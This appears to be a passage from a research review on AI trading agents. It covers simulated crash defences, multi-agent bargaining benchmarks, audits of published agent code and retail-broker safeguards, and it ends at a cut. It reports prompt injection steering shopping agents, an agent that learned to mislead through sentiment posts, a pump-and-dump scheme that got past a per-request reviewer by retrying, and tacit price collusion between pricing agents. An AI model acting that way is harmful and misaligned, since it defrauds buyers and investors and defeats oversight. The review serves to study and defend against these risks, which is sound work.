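The agents' own orders can trigger the freeze even in an hour with no shock. This happens 2.4 times an hour on average with 400 Gemini agents and 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents. With a looser trigger of five standard deviations, the averages drop to 1.5 and 0.2. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so under the stricter trigger the Gemini agents can't place new orders for about 24 minutes of a calm hour, and the DeepSeek agents can't for about six. Luna agents don't trade in a calm hour, so the freeze doesn't affect them. Combined with hard limits, the looser trigger still keeps the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

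When the freeze and hard limits are both on, the Gemini agents' trading drops from 9.8% of their holdings per hour to 4.1%, and the cap on positions seems to explain most of the drop. Much of their trading is buying after small falls, and an agent that already owns 300 shares can't buy more under a 300-share cap. Doubling the cap restores their lost trading and changes the falls under hard limits by at most 0.1 points.

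Wang and Saxena report the number of trades lost in calm hours, but not the lost profit. Some of those trades must have been worth making, since any share priced below $100 in this market is a bargain. The simulation also doesn't measure the cost of corroboration, because it includes no true headline that an agent could have profited from by acting before a second source appeared.

A freeze could also trap owners in a stock that really is losing value. In a simulation that tested this, the share's true value fell by 8%. Without defences, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind owners who just held the stock. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

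The agents' slowness helps explain this. The value traders close half of any gap between price and value in about 21 seconds, so after two minutes the price has almost fully adjusted to the bad news. An agent that needs 240 seconds to decide sells too late to avoid the loss, and its sale only pushes the price below what the share is now worth.

This result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a single owner would gain from a freeze. The defences applied to every agent in the market, and much of the benefit comes from other people's agents not selling. An owner with a much faster agent might still do better by selling first. But the market gets worse if every agent speeds up. When 400 DeepSeek agents decide every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the outside crash deepens to 35.9%. With the freeze and hard limits, the crash stays at about 9.2%.

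### When the crash gets weaker

In a check on the simulated agents, Luna made each agent's decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five runs with 400, the same as with the recorded probabilities.

They also changed the market and the agents in various ways. These are the changes that weakened the headline crash most, plus a test that mixed the three models. All the other rows use DeepSeek agents:

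| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Price impact doesn't rise in a panic | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
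| Decisions every 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |

Several reasonable changes remove the crash with 200 agents. Of the changes tested, only varied timing removes the crash with 400 agents, and even with varied timing, 600 agents crash the market in 97% of runs. In all 15 settings tested, the freeze and hard limits kept the falls within 1.1 percentage points of those without agents.

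The agents sell their whole position at once because the models did so in the snapshots. Other tests have found much smaller orders. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average orders of 0.26% to 3.65% of an investor's wealth in examples from two existing market simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket. If agents sold so little of their holdings after a headline, several hundred of them would barely move Wang and Saxena's market.

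The two results may describe different situations, since an alarming report probably leads to larger orders than routine news. In the *Fake News, Real Crashes* tests, a fabricated report typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power.

Telling agents to be careful doesn't reliably shrink their orders. Cao and colleagues gave the simulated investors five increasingly cautious descriptions. In five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, average order size rose at least once as the description became more cautious. For StockAgent's value investors, it rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of wealth between the two most cautious descriptions. In their proposed alternative, the language model only interprets the news and an explicit formula sets the order size. This design responded more consistently to changes in risk preference. An owner who wants small orders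 is probably better off using a formula or a hard cap than a prompt.

**Shared timing.** Real agents don't all run on a 240-second clock. The October experiment provides some evidence of how close together in time they trade. In groups whose agents couldn't communicate, 14% to 53% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member selling the same stock. In groups whose agents could, the range was 40% to 91%, and each had a higher share than the isolated group running the same model.

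Some of this clustering occurred because the experiment started every agent in the same part of the morning. Thirty minutes is also a long time in the simulation. If 400 agents spread their sales evenly over that period, they would sell about 67 shares per second, and the formula above gives a price fall of less than 1%. The experiment supports the claim that agents tend to sell together, but not that they do it fast enough to cause a crash. It also couldn't test for a crash, because its pretend orders didn't affect prices.

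The same experiment suggests that communication can sometimes help. On one message board, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 staggered their selling prices so that they wouldn't all sell at once.

Selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price in the simulated market by 2.6%, roughly as it would for a thinly traded share. A deeper market takes proportionally more agents to crash. A crash was almost certain with 600 agents in a market twice as deep, 1,500 in one five times as deep, and 3,000 in one ten times as deep. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is only about 1% of the agent-run accounts at one US broker. But those agents would all have to own the same stock and react to the same headline within the same few minutes, which seems much less likely for a large company with many kinds of investors.

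In every test except the one with true bad news, the share is always worth $100 and the value traders always know it, so every fall is a mistake that the market soon corrects. This favours any defence that stops agents from selling. In a long decline, such a defence would make an agent that had reached its loss limit keep its shares while they lost more value. The test with true bad news covers only a single drop, so the cost of a halt during a long decline is still unknown. The simulation may also understate the crash after a convincing hoax, because real buyers don't know the true value and might disappear.

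### Other simulated markets

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) also found that what agents read matters more than how many there are. Its market has no value traders, only language-model agents and random traders, and everyone sees an estimate of the share's true value. With accurate information, prices got closer to true value as agents replaced random traders.

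The researchers then gave every agent the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with only random traders. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The misleading commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so these results may overstate the effect of false information alone.

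Ross and colleagues attribute the damage to correlated errors, which also limit how much a voting team gains from adding members. In a test of seven models, averaging over any number of agents would still have left about half of a single model's error variance.

More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. Mixing suppliers would therefore be a weak defence, which is consistent with Wang and Saxena's main test, where the population was mixed. The evidence for a link with capability is limited because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so aren't independent.

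Some experiments seem to point the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic study of herding, in which investors receive a private hint about a share's value and see what others have traded. Finance professionals ignored their own hint and traded on other people's actions in about 20% of decisions. Four older language models did so in 0% to 9% of decisions, and when they did, they traded against the crowd. Agents likewise kept prices near fundamental value in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), which used an experiment where human traders tend to produce bubbles.

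These findings are compatible with the crash simulations. Hansen and Lee define herding as following others despite having different information, and they gave each agent its own hint. In Wang and Saxena's market, the agents all read the same headline and respond to it in the same way, so they could all sell at once without copying each other. The 2025 market experiment also found that agents' final wealth varied less than people's, which suggests that the agents used more similar strategies.

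Giving agents separate information doesn't always make them act differently. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. When the fund was clearly healthy, language-model agents never withdrew, while agents trained by trial and error all did. When the fund's health was uncertain, identical language-model agents made different guesses about what the others would do, and their withdrawals became unpredictable. Giving each agent its own imprecise signal about the fund made their decisions more alike.

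All of these results come from simulated markets, and the survey *Agentic Trading* recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses. Standard measures of herding exist, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to agents trading in live markets. Regulators would need records from several firms to apply these measures, but the studies it reviewed recorded coordination only within a single firm's system or a simulated market.

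## Experiments with rival agents in bargaining and shared markets

Similar agents can cause a crash even if they make no agreement and have nothing to gain from each other. Agents that bargain or compete for different owners raise other problems. One agent may gain by deceiving another, and some cooperation between agents is itself harmful, as when two sellers' agents settle on a high price that their customers then have to pay.

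### Three levels of efficiency

When agents are rivals, efficiency can mean the result for one agent's owner, the combined result for the parties to a deal, or the result for the whole market, including people who had no say in the deal. A defence can improve one of these and make another worse.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for an item and a seller would accept as little as $80. At any price in between, their combined gain is $20. If the seller's agent learns the buyer's limit, it can charge $100 and take the whole $20. The leak leaves the buyer with no gain, but the combined gain is still $20.

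Now suppose the buyer's agent keeps the limit secret, which lowers the price to $90 but makes one negotiation in ten fail. This defence raises the buyer's average gain from nothing to $9, but it reduces the combined gain from $20 to $18, a security tax of $2.

### Bargaining and trading in WeClawArena

*WeClawArena* tests agents on 124 tasks that involve several owners, including 24 bargaining tasks and eight of the committee trading tasks described earlier. In a bargaining task, a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and a finance approver must complete a purchase. The buyer's agent can read its owner's budget and the seller's agent can read its owner's price list, but neither may reveal the protected figures. The task is complete only if the purchase, sale and approval records agree on the terms.

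Each task has a version with no attack and four attacked versions, one for each kind of harm:

| Harm | Example | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | The agents can't reach an agreement | 18% |
| Security | An agent relies on forged evidence | 36% |
| Privacy | A buyer's spending limit reaches the seller | 27% |
| Governance | A purchase goes through without valid approval | 43% |

Fixed checks on the final records determine whether the agents completed the task. A language model separately judges whether the attack caused the intended harm, and it must find evidence linking the attack to the harm.

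Two cases illustrate the difference between collaboration and security failures. In an auction, collaboration failed when the buyers' agents coordinated on bids so low that none met the seller's minimum, and the sale fell through. In a bargaining task, a buyer's agent took a false price from an untrusted source and completed the purchase at that price. This was a security failure because an attacker had chosen the price, even though the records matched and the task counted as complete.

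Of the 757 attacked runs in which the agents completed the task, 117 also ended in the harm the attacker intended, and a firm that counted only completed deals would have missed all of them.

The safest of the eight models also completed the most tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Bargaining completed, all versions | Trading completed, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
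| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 3.0% | 63.3% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.6% | 40.5% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4% | 25.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.7% | 51.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 32.3% | 29.1% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.0% | 55.6% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.0% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.2% | 32.9% | 19.2% | 30.0% |

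Across all eight models, the rank correlation between completing tasks and resisting attacks is 0.36, which is weakly positive, so there is no sign that safer models were less useful. But the experiment compared different models, not the same model with and without a defence, so it doesn't show how much any particular defence would reduce task completion.

Some of the agents' apparent safety also comes from incompetence. In three-quarters of the runs where the attack failed, the agents failed the task too. Kimi K2 Thinking completed the fewest tasks, and attacks succeeded against it less often than against four of the other models.

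The trading scores are too close together to rank the models. They range from 8 to 14 completed runs out of 40, and most of those runs were under attack. They also measure whether the committee followed its rules, not whether its order made money.

### A marketplace of buyers and sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. If a customer wants a particular dish from a restaurant with parking, for example, the customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. A second set of tasks involves hiring contractors. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

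The experimenters measure the result for each customer as follows:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. For example, a meal with an average price of $10 is worth $20 to the customer, so buying it for $9 gives a benefit of $11. If the customer required parking and the restaurant has none, the benefit is −$9, though the restaurant still receives $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these benefits over all customers.

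With an ordinary keyword search, agents running the leading commercial models did better than they would have by simply choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about amenities. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. A defence that stopped customers' agents from questioning businesses would remove the benefit of asking about amenities.

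The researchers then let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. These results measure where payments went, but not how much worse off customers were. A customer who falls for a fake award may still get a good meal at a fair price.

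Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which may lead businesses to invest in speed instead of quality.

This bias could also make security more expensive. A seller's agent that has a second model check its offers may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't, because the check delays its offer. The seller would lose fewer sales this way if customers' agents waited for several offers before choosing, but the experiment didn't test such a rule.

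### Persuasion and expert fraud

The misleading businesses in that market followed a tactic the researchers had written, but a trading agent can also learn to mislead others because it is profitable. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading program control of a small language model that wrote social media posts. The program learned by trial and error and was rewarded according to the change in its portfolio's value. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to trade and how positive its next post should be. Another agent read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of their sentiment.

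The program learned to raise its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts, though it was not explicitly rewarded for deception. Forecasting alone was not reliably profitable. In tests without the other agent, the program averaged a loss on five of nine securities during hours it hadn't trained on. Influencing a trader that treated posts as true may have been easier to learn than forecasting.

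Byrd designed the other agent to follow sentiment, so the experiment shows that the incentive exists but does not measure how much such a program could earn from more sceptical traders. The obvious defence is to stop a trading agent from posting about securities it trades. The owner would count the lost profit as a security tax, although part of that profit came from misleading other people.

A seller can also exploit a customer who cannot check its advice. If a mechanic says a gearbox needs replacing, the customer may not know even after the repair whether it was necessary. Economists call services like this credence goods. Financial advice has a similar problem, because a bad recommendation can make money by luck. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play both experts and customers in a standard credence-goods experiment.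 Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, cite that work as evidence that expert agents can sustain fraud.

An invented example shows how fraud can harm honest sellers as well. Suppose a repair costs $200 and is worth $300 to a customer who needs it, but nothing to one who doesn't. If a share h of recommendations are honest, accepting one is worthwhile on average only when:

300 × h > 200

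If fewer than two-thirds of mechanics are honest, a sensible agent acting for a customer refuses every repair. The refusals protect customers from fraud, but some customers go without repairs they need, and honest mechanics lose business. Making fraudulent mechanics liable would avoid this, but Erlei and Meub note that fraud by experts is often impossible to prove.

### Manipulation made of ordinary requests

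In a pump-and-dump scheme, the organisers buy an asset, promote it in posts to raise its price, and sell to the people who believed them. Buying, posting and selling are all ordinary actions, but the plan that connects them makes them manipulation.

Li and colleagues tested whether a safeguard that reviews one request at a time can stop such a scheme. They assigned roles on a virtual exchange to ten agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. They instructed one agent, playing a large investor, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, so the experiment doesn't show that agents invent such schemes by themselves.

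In four of the eight runs, a language model reviewed each financial request and could allow, flag or block it. Flagging left a record but didn't stop the request. The reviewer had access to the requesting agent's recent messages, but not to its inbox or what the other agents had written, and it couldn't flag or block messages.

One scheme unfolded like this:

1. In round 1, the large investor created a token, kept 35 million units and privately asked the promoter to build enthusiasm. The reviewer flagged the launch.
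2. In round 2, the promoter bought some, publicly predicted that the price would rise three to five times, and privately planned to sell in round 5. The reviewer flagged the purchase. A small investor then bought the token, citing the promoter's analysis, and the reviewer allowed it.
3. In round 3, the two organisers tried to sell and the reviewer blocked them.
4. In rounds 49 to 52, the large investor tried to sell four more times and the reviewer blocked every attempt.
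5. In round 53, the large investor tried again. The reviewer put the request in a different category of abuse and only flagged it. By the end of the round, the investor had no tokens left and about $17,000 more in cash.

The logs don't prove that the last request caused the sale or show that anyone lost money. The small investor had sold half its tokens in round 3, and it then had slightly more cash than before it bought them.

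In the four runs with the safeguard, the reviewer labeled 2,878 requests as some form of abuse but blocked only 17.5% of them. It blocked 45.8% of those it labeled pump-and-dump and 11.2% of those labeled coordinated manipulation. Coordination is probably harder to judge from a single request because the evidence is spread over several agents' messages and holdings.

Reviewing each request separately also gives agents a reason to keep trying. If the reviewer blocked each attempt independently with a probability of 45.8%, an agent that tried five times would have only a 2% chance of being blocked every time. The four blocks in a row suggest that the reviewer's decisions weren't independent, but the large investor needed only one attempt to get through.

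Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, carrying unresolved suspicion over to later requests. This would have made the fifth attempt harder, but an honest investor whose sale the reviewer wrongly blocked might remain unable to sell while the price fell.

The safeguard's security tax is unknown. The reviewer blocked 9.3% of all requests, but the same model assigned the categories and made the decisions, so its mistakes weren't counted independently. In the rising market, the large investor gained an average of 6.8% with the safeguard and 46.6% without it. A market maker, which earns fees by standing ready to trade, gained an average of 8.7% with it and lost 25.0% without it. These results would fit a safeguard that costs one owner money while protecting another, but each average covers only two runs, and the agents' scores weren't all recorded at the same time.

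### How two sellers keep prices high

Agents can raise prices without a secret plan. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit but gave no instruction to cooperate, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

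The market is simple enough to work through. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are:

q₁ = 100 × E₁ ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + 1), where E₁ = e^((2 − p₁) ÷ 0.25)

E₂ is the same expression with p₂. Buyers' surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay, is 25 × ln(E₁ + E₂ + 1), measured against buying nothing.

At a price of about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. This is the competitive price. A single company that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. The table compares these two outcomes with one in which seller A undercuts:

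| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Sellers together | Buyers' surplus | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| A charges 1.65, B charges 1.93 | 41.2 | 19.5 | 60.6 | 46.4 | 107.1 |

If the sellers move together from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their joint profit rises by 22.9 and buyers lose 38.8. The other 15.9 of the buyers' loss goes to nobody, because some buyers stop buying. If A then undercuts, A earns more and the sellers together earn less, but buyers and sellers combined are better off.

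Undercutting earns A an extra 7.4 in that period. But if B responds by returning to the competitive price, and A has to follow, A earns 11.4 less in every later period than it did at the monopoly price. A seller that expects this response therefore has a reason to keep its price high, even without an agreement.

The GPT-4 agents kept their prices high under both prompts that Fish and colleagues tried. When the prompt told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability, the sellers' profits were close to the monopoly level. When it mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still averaged 1.69.

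The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. The researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next step. The agent's price rose by an average of 0.039. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, so avoiding a price war probably explains only part of the high prices.

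The behaviour isn't limited to GPT-4. The average price was 1.79 when the experiment was repeated with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The same tendency appeared in repeated auctions between two bidders. When the bidders were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often. The extra profit came from the auctioneer. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that decided how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them.

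An owner acting alone doesn't necessarily benefit from a cooperative agent. When Fish and colleagues had agents with the two prompts compete, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. An owner also can't discover the risk of collusion by asking the model, since ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant into collusion.

### Bringing the price down

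In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the prompt that favours high prices, and in 29% of runs with the prompt that mentions undercutting.

Garra then tested three ways of lowering prices: a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored, a hidden penalty that reduced a seller's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level, and an extra seller that set random prices around that level.

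The table shows the average price with the prompt that favours high prices. The last two columns use the formulas above to estimate the sellers' profit, before any penalty, and buyers' surplus if both sellers charged that average:

| Measure | Average price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 62 | 48 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 53 | 61 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 47 | 68 |

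With both the warning and the penalty, buyers gained more than sellers lost, so neither had a security tax for the market as a whole. A firm that measured only the sellers' profits would find a security tax of 9 for the warning and 15 for the penalty.

The extra seller lowered the average price to 1.33, below the new competitive level of 1.38. Adding a seller isn't directly comparable with the other measures, because it gives buyers another product to choose from. It is also harder to put into practice, since someone has to run a real business. The results are preliminary, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and measure. With the prompt that mentions undercutting, the average price was higher with the warning (1.45) than without it (1.40), which may be chance.

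### Limits on communication and disclosure

Restricting what agents can tell each other is a common defence, and its costs depend on whose results count. The table gives the likely effects of five limits:

| Limit | One owner | Participants together | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a buyer's price limit from the seller | Buyer pays less | Some deals fail | Loses the value of the failed deals |
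| Ban messages between competing sellers | Seller loses a way to coordinate | Sellers' joint profit may fall | Buyers may pay less |
| Hide sellers' prices from each other | Seller knows less about its competition | Price cuts become harder to punish | Prices may fall, if buyers can still compare them |
| Show a buyer's agent fewer businesses | Buyer may choose better | Unlisted businesses lose sales | Unclear |
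| Make promoters disclose what they own | Promoter may lose profit | Organisers of a scheme lose | Other investors are better informed |

In *WeClawArena*, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked nothing in the 106 privacy attacks that the judge scored, but it completed 35.5% of tasks under those attacks, compared with 61.3% without an attack. These results cover every kind of task, so they don't show how many bargains failed because an agent was too guarded.

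**Messages between sellers.** A ban on messages between sellers wouldn't be enough to stop collusion, because the pricing agents kept prices high without any messages. A ban might still help, since Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had ways to communicate and used them to collude. Measuring the benefit of a ban would require running the same market with and without messages. Any ban should leave buyers free to question sellers, since those conversations produced much of the benefit in the Microsoft marketplace.

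A seller that can't see its competitor's prices may still detect a price cut from a drop in its own sales. In the two-seller example, B's sales fall from 36 units to 21 when A undercuts, so B could respond without knowing A's price. Hiding prices would probably be more effective at preventing this response where sales vary a lot for other reasons, because B couldn't be sure that a price cut had caused the drop.

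**Fewer search results.** When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer. Limiting these agents to a short list would therefore benefit their customers, making the security tax negative. It would also give whoever runs the search more power over which businesses make a sale. An agent that compared offers properly might do better with the long list.

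In the token scheme, the promoter publicly predicted a large rise while privately planning to sell. If a label on the post had shown how much of the token the promoter owned, the small investor's agent would have had a reason to doubt the prediction. A general disclosure rule would also make honest investors reveal their positions, which could help competitors trade against them. Requiring disclosure only from agents that publicly recommend an asset would reduce that risk.

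## Audits, deployed products and incidents

The experiments so far tested attacks and defences under conditions that researchers chose. In deployed systems, the danger depends on which defences designers build in, what brokers allow customers' agents to do, and what the law requires. Most of the evidence comes from papers, source code and product pages, and very little from observing agents that trade real money.

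### Ratings of 15 published designs

Before running the simulated crashes in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena checked whether published trading agents have the defences that the simulation would test. They started with 127 candidate papers from 2023 to early 2026 and kept the 15, including TradingAgents, that gave enough detail to assess an agent that makes its own trading decisions.

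Two experts used a checklist to give each design nine ratings. Four concern market stress and five concern security:

| What the rating covers | No credit | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a coming crash | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reacting quickly to a shock | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Containing losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recovering after a crash | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| False information | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions | 2 | 12 | 1 |
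| Misuse of tools | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Tampering with memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Harm by a compromised agent | 6 | 7 | 2 |

No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None combines a record of where each news item came from with a rule that a second source must confirm it.

All nine full ratings went to designs that leave out the features an attacker would exploit. MarketSenseAI, for example, analyses stored documents instead of calling live tools and has no long-term memory to corrupt. Alpha-GPT 2.0 suggests trading strategies to a person and places no orders. Wang and Saxena conclude that greater autonomy gives attackers more to exploit, while strict security reduces autonomy. The ratings don't measure what these designs lose by doing less, so we can't infer a security tax from them.

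A rating also depends on what the paper describes. "No credit" means that the paper gives no evidence of a defence, though a running system might still have one. Partial credit doesn't mean that a defence works. Six designs earned partial credit for defending against false information because they combine several views, for instance by voting or debate. Yet in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, by the same researchers, a debating team was fooled about as often as a single agent.

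The individual scores probably depend on who assigns them. When Wang and Saxena had language models assess the same designs, the models' ratings differed from the experts' in 53% of cases. The finding that no paper describes a halt mechanism outside the model is more reliable, because a single counterexample would refute it and the experts found none.

### What the code contains

Seven of the 15 designs have an official code release. Wang and Saxena had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each release three times with the same checklist and cite the lines of code behind each rating. Separate software searched for code that places orders, runs other programs, stores data or limits risk. The three readings agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings, and a further check of the cited lines settled the other seven.

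A paper is a fairly weak guide to the software released with it. The ratings of the code matched the ratings of the papers in 39 of 63 cases, or 62%, but most of the ratings are partial, so random pairing would produce a match about 46% of the time. Claude was also given the paper ratings to help it find the relevant code, which may have raised the agreement.

Where the ratings differed, the code scored better in 21 cases and worse in three. Ten of the 21 improvements arose because none of the releases can place an order. They print decisions or run backtests, so they can't misuse a brokerage account until somebody connects them to one.

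None of the seven audited releases enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or any other loss limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number the model writes in its report. FinAgent has stop-loss code, but the program never runs it. This is a serious gap for anyone who builds a live agent from one of these releases and assumes the limits are included. It isn't evidence that live agents trade without limits, because a research prototype with no order path has no real position to cap, and a firm or broker may add its own controls before any order reaches the market.

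All three ratings that fell belong to QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that are missing from the release. FinMem's cautious mode and the contest ContestTrade is named for exist in the code but are switched off. An owner who chose one of these systems for its published safety features could end up without them.

The audit also found weaknesses that aren't apparent from the papers. Two releases run code written by the language model directly on the owner's computer without isolating it, so a hostile news item could harm the computer as well as cause a bad trade. Four store memories and reuse them without checking their contents. Two can expose the passwords used to fetch data. Isolating model-written code and protecting passwords are ordinary software engineering, and there is no obvious reason why either would make a team trade worse, though the audit didn't test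 any repairs.

Twelve of the 15 papers used models from the GPT-4 family, while TradingAgents now runs on GPT-6 Sol by default. The newer model may be harder to fool, but upgrading to it doesn't add missing safeguards, such as a loss limit, to the surrounding software.

### Agents at retail brokers

Live trading by customers' own agents is new. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported in May that Robinhood, a US broker with about 27 million funded customers, would let customers connect agents to a trading account. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have since done the same, according to Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes*.

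Robinhood customers pick an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT and connect it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents use outside services. The company has since added agents inside its own app, so customers no longer need an outside one.

The number of agent accounts grew from zero to more than 70,000 by early July, according to The Information, and to more than 150,000 by September, according to Wang and Saxena. On Robinhood's October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held over $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is well under a tenth of one percent of the platform's total assets, which were reported on the same call as nearly $400 billion.

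Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts held $250 million, an average of about $1,700 each. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from slightly different dates. Each agent in the crash simulations held much more, $30,000 of stock. The 400 agents in the main simulation held $12 million, or about 5% of the total in Robinhood's agent accounts. The 1,500 agents that crashed a deeper simulated market equal only about 1% of the number of those accounts, but they held $45 million of one stock, or about 18% of the total. Crashing a thinly traded stock would take less.

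Retail accounts at one broker therefore currently look too small to crash a large company's shares. That could change if the accounts keep growing, and the calculation leaves out other brokers and professional funds.

### Permissions, limits and confirmations

Robinhood's safeguards mostly limit what an agent can touch and tell the customer what it is doing:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
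|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent can trade only with money the customer deposits there | The agent can lose all of that money |
| Trade approval | The customer reviews each trade before the agent places it | The customer can let the agent trade without asking |
| Order preview | Simulates an order and returns warnings | The agent may be able to place an order without a preview |
| Alerts and pause | The customer hears about each trade and can stop the agent | The alert comes after the trade |

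Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that an agent would have access only to the funds in the separate account. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes an early version in which agents could only buy shares and sell shares they owned, so a customer could lose no more than the deposit. The company planned to add options, futures and cryptocurrency. Its risk warnings say that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If agents could use those strategies, a customer could lose more than the deposit.

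Because of the limit, money outside the account can't benefit from the agent's good decisions. But the customer chooses how much to deposit and can change it, so this drawback is probably small for anyone still deciding whether to trust the agent.

The limit applies only to trading. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past transactions. A prompt injection could therefore expose private data even if it never caused a trade. Letting the agent read only its own account would reduce this risk, but the agent could no longer assess the customer's whole portfolio, which is one of the uses Robinhood advertises. If customers could choose which accounts to share, each could decide how to make this trade-off.

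According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default. They should stop many plain errors, such as an order for 1,000 shares instead of ten. They are weaker against fabricated news unless the customer checks an independent source, because the customer may have seen the same false report or may know about it only from the agent's explanation.

Approvals also interfere with continuous trading. Robinhood says customers will soon be able to have agents research and trade around the clock. With approvals on, trades would have to wait while the customer slept, so customers might turn approvals off.

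Alerts, and the pause button that Axios describes, depend on the customer noticing a problem and acting in time. The false Associated Press report in 2013 caused its damage within three minutes. An automatic order freeze would not depend on the customer. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

Robinhood says in its terms that it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders those agents place. Customers therefore have good reason to want strong safeguards, but they may be unable to judge them well because they can't see how an agent handles a planted report until it receives one.

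### An attack and an accident

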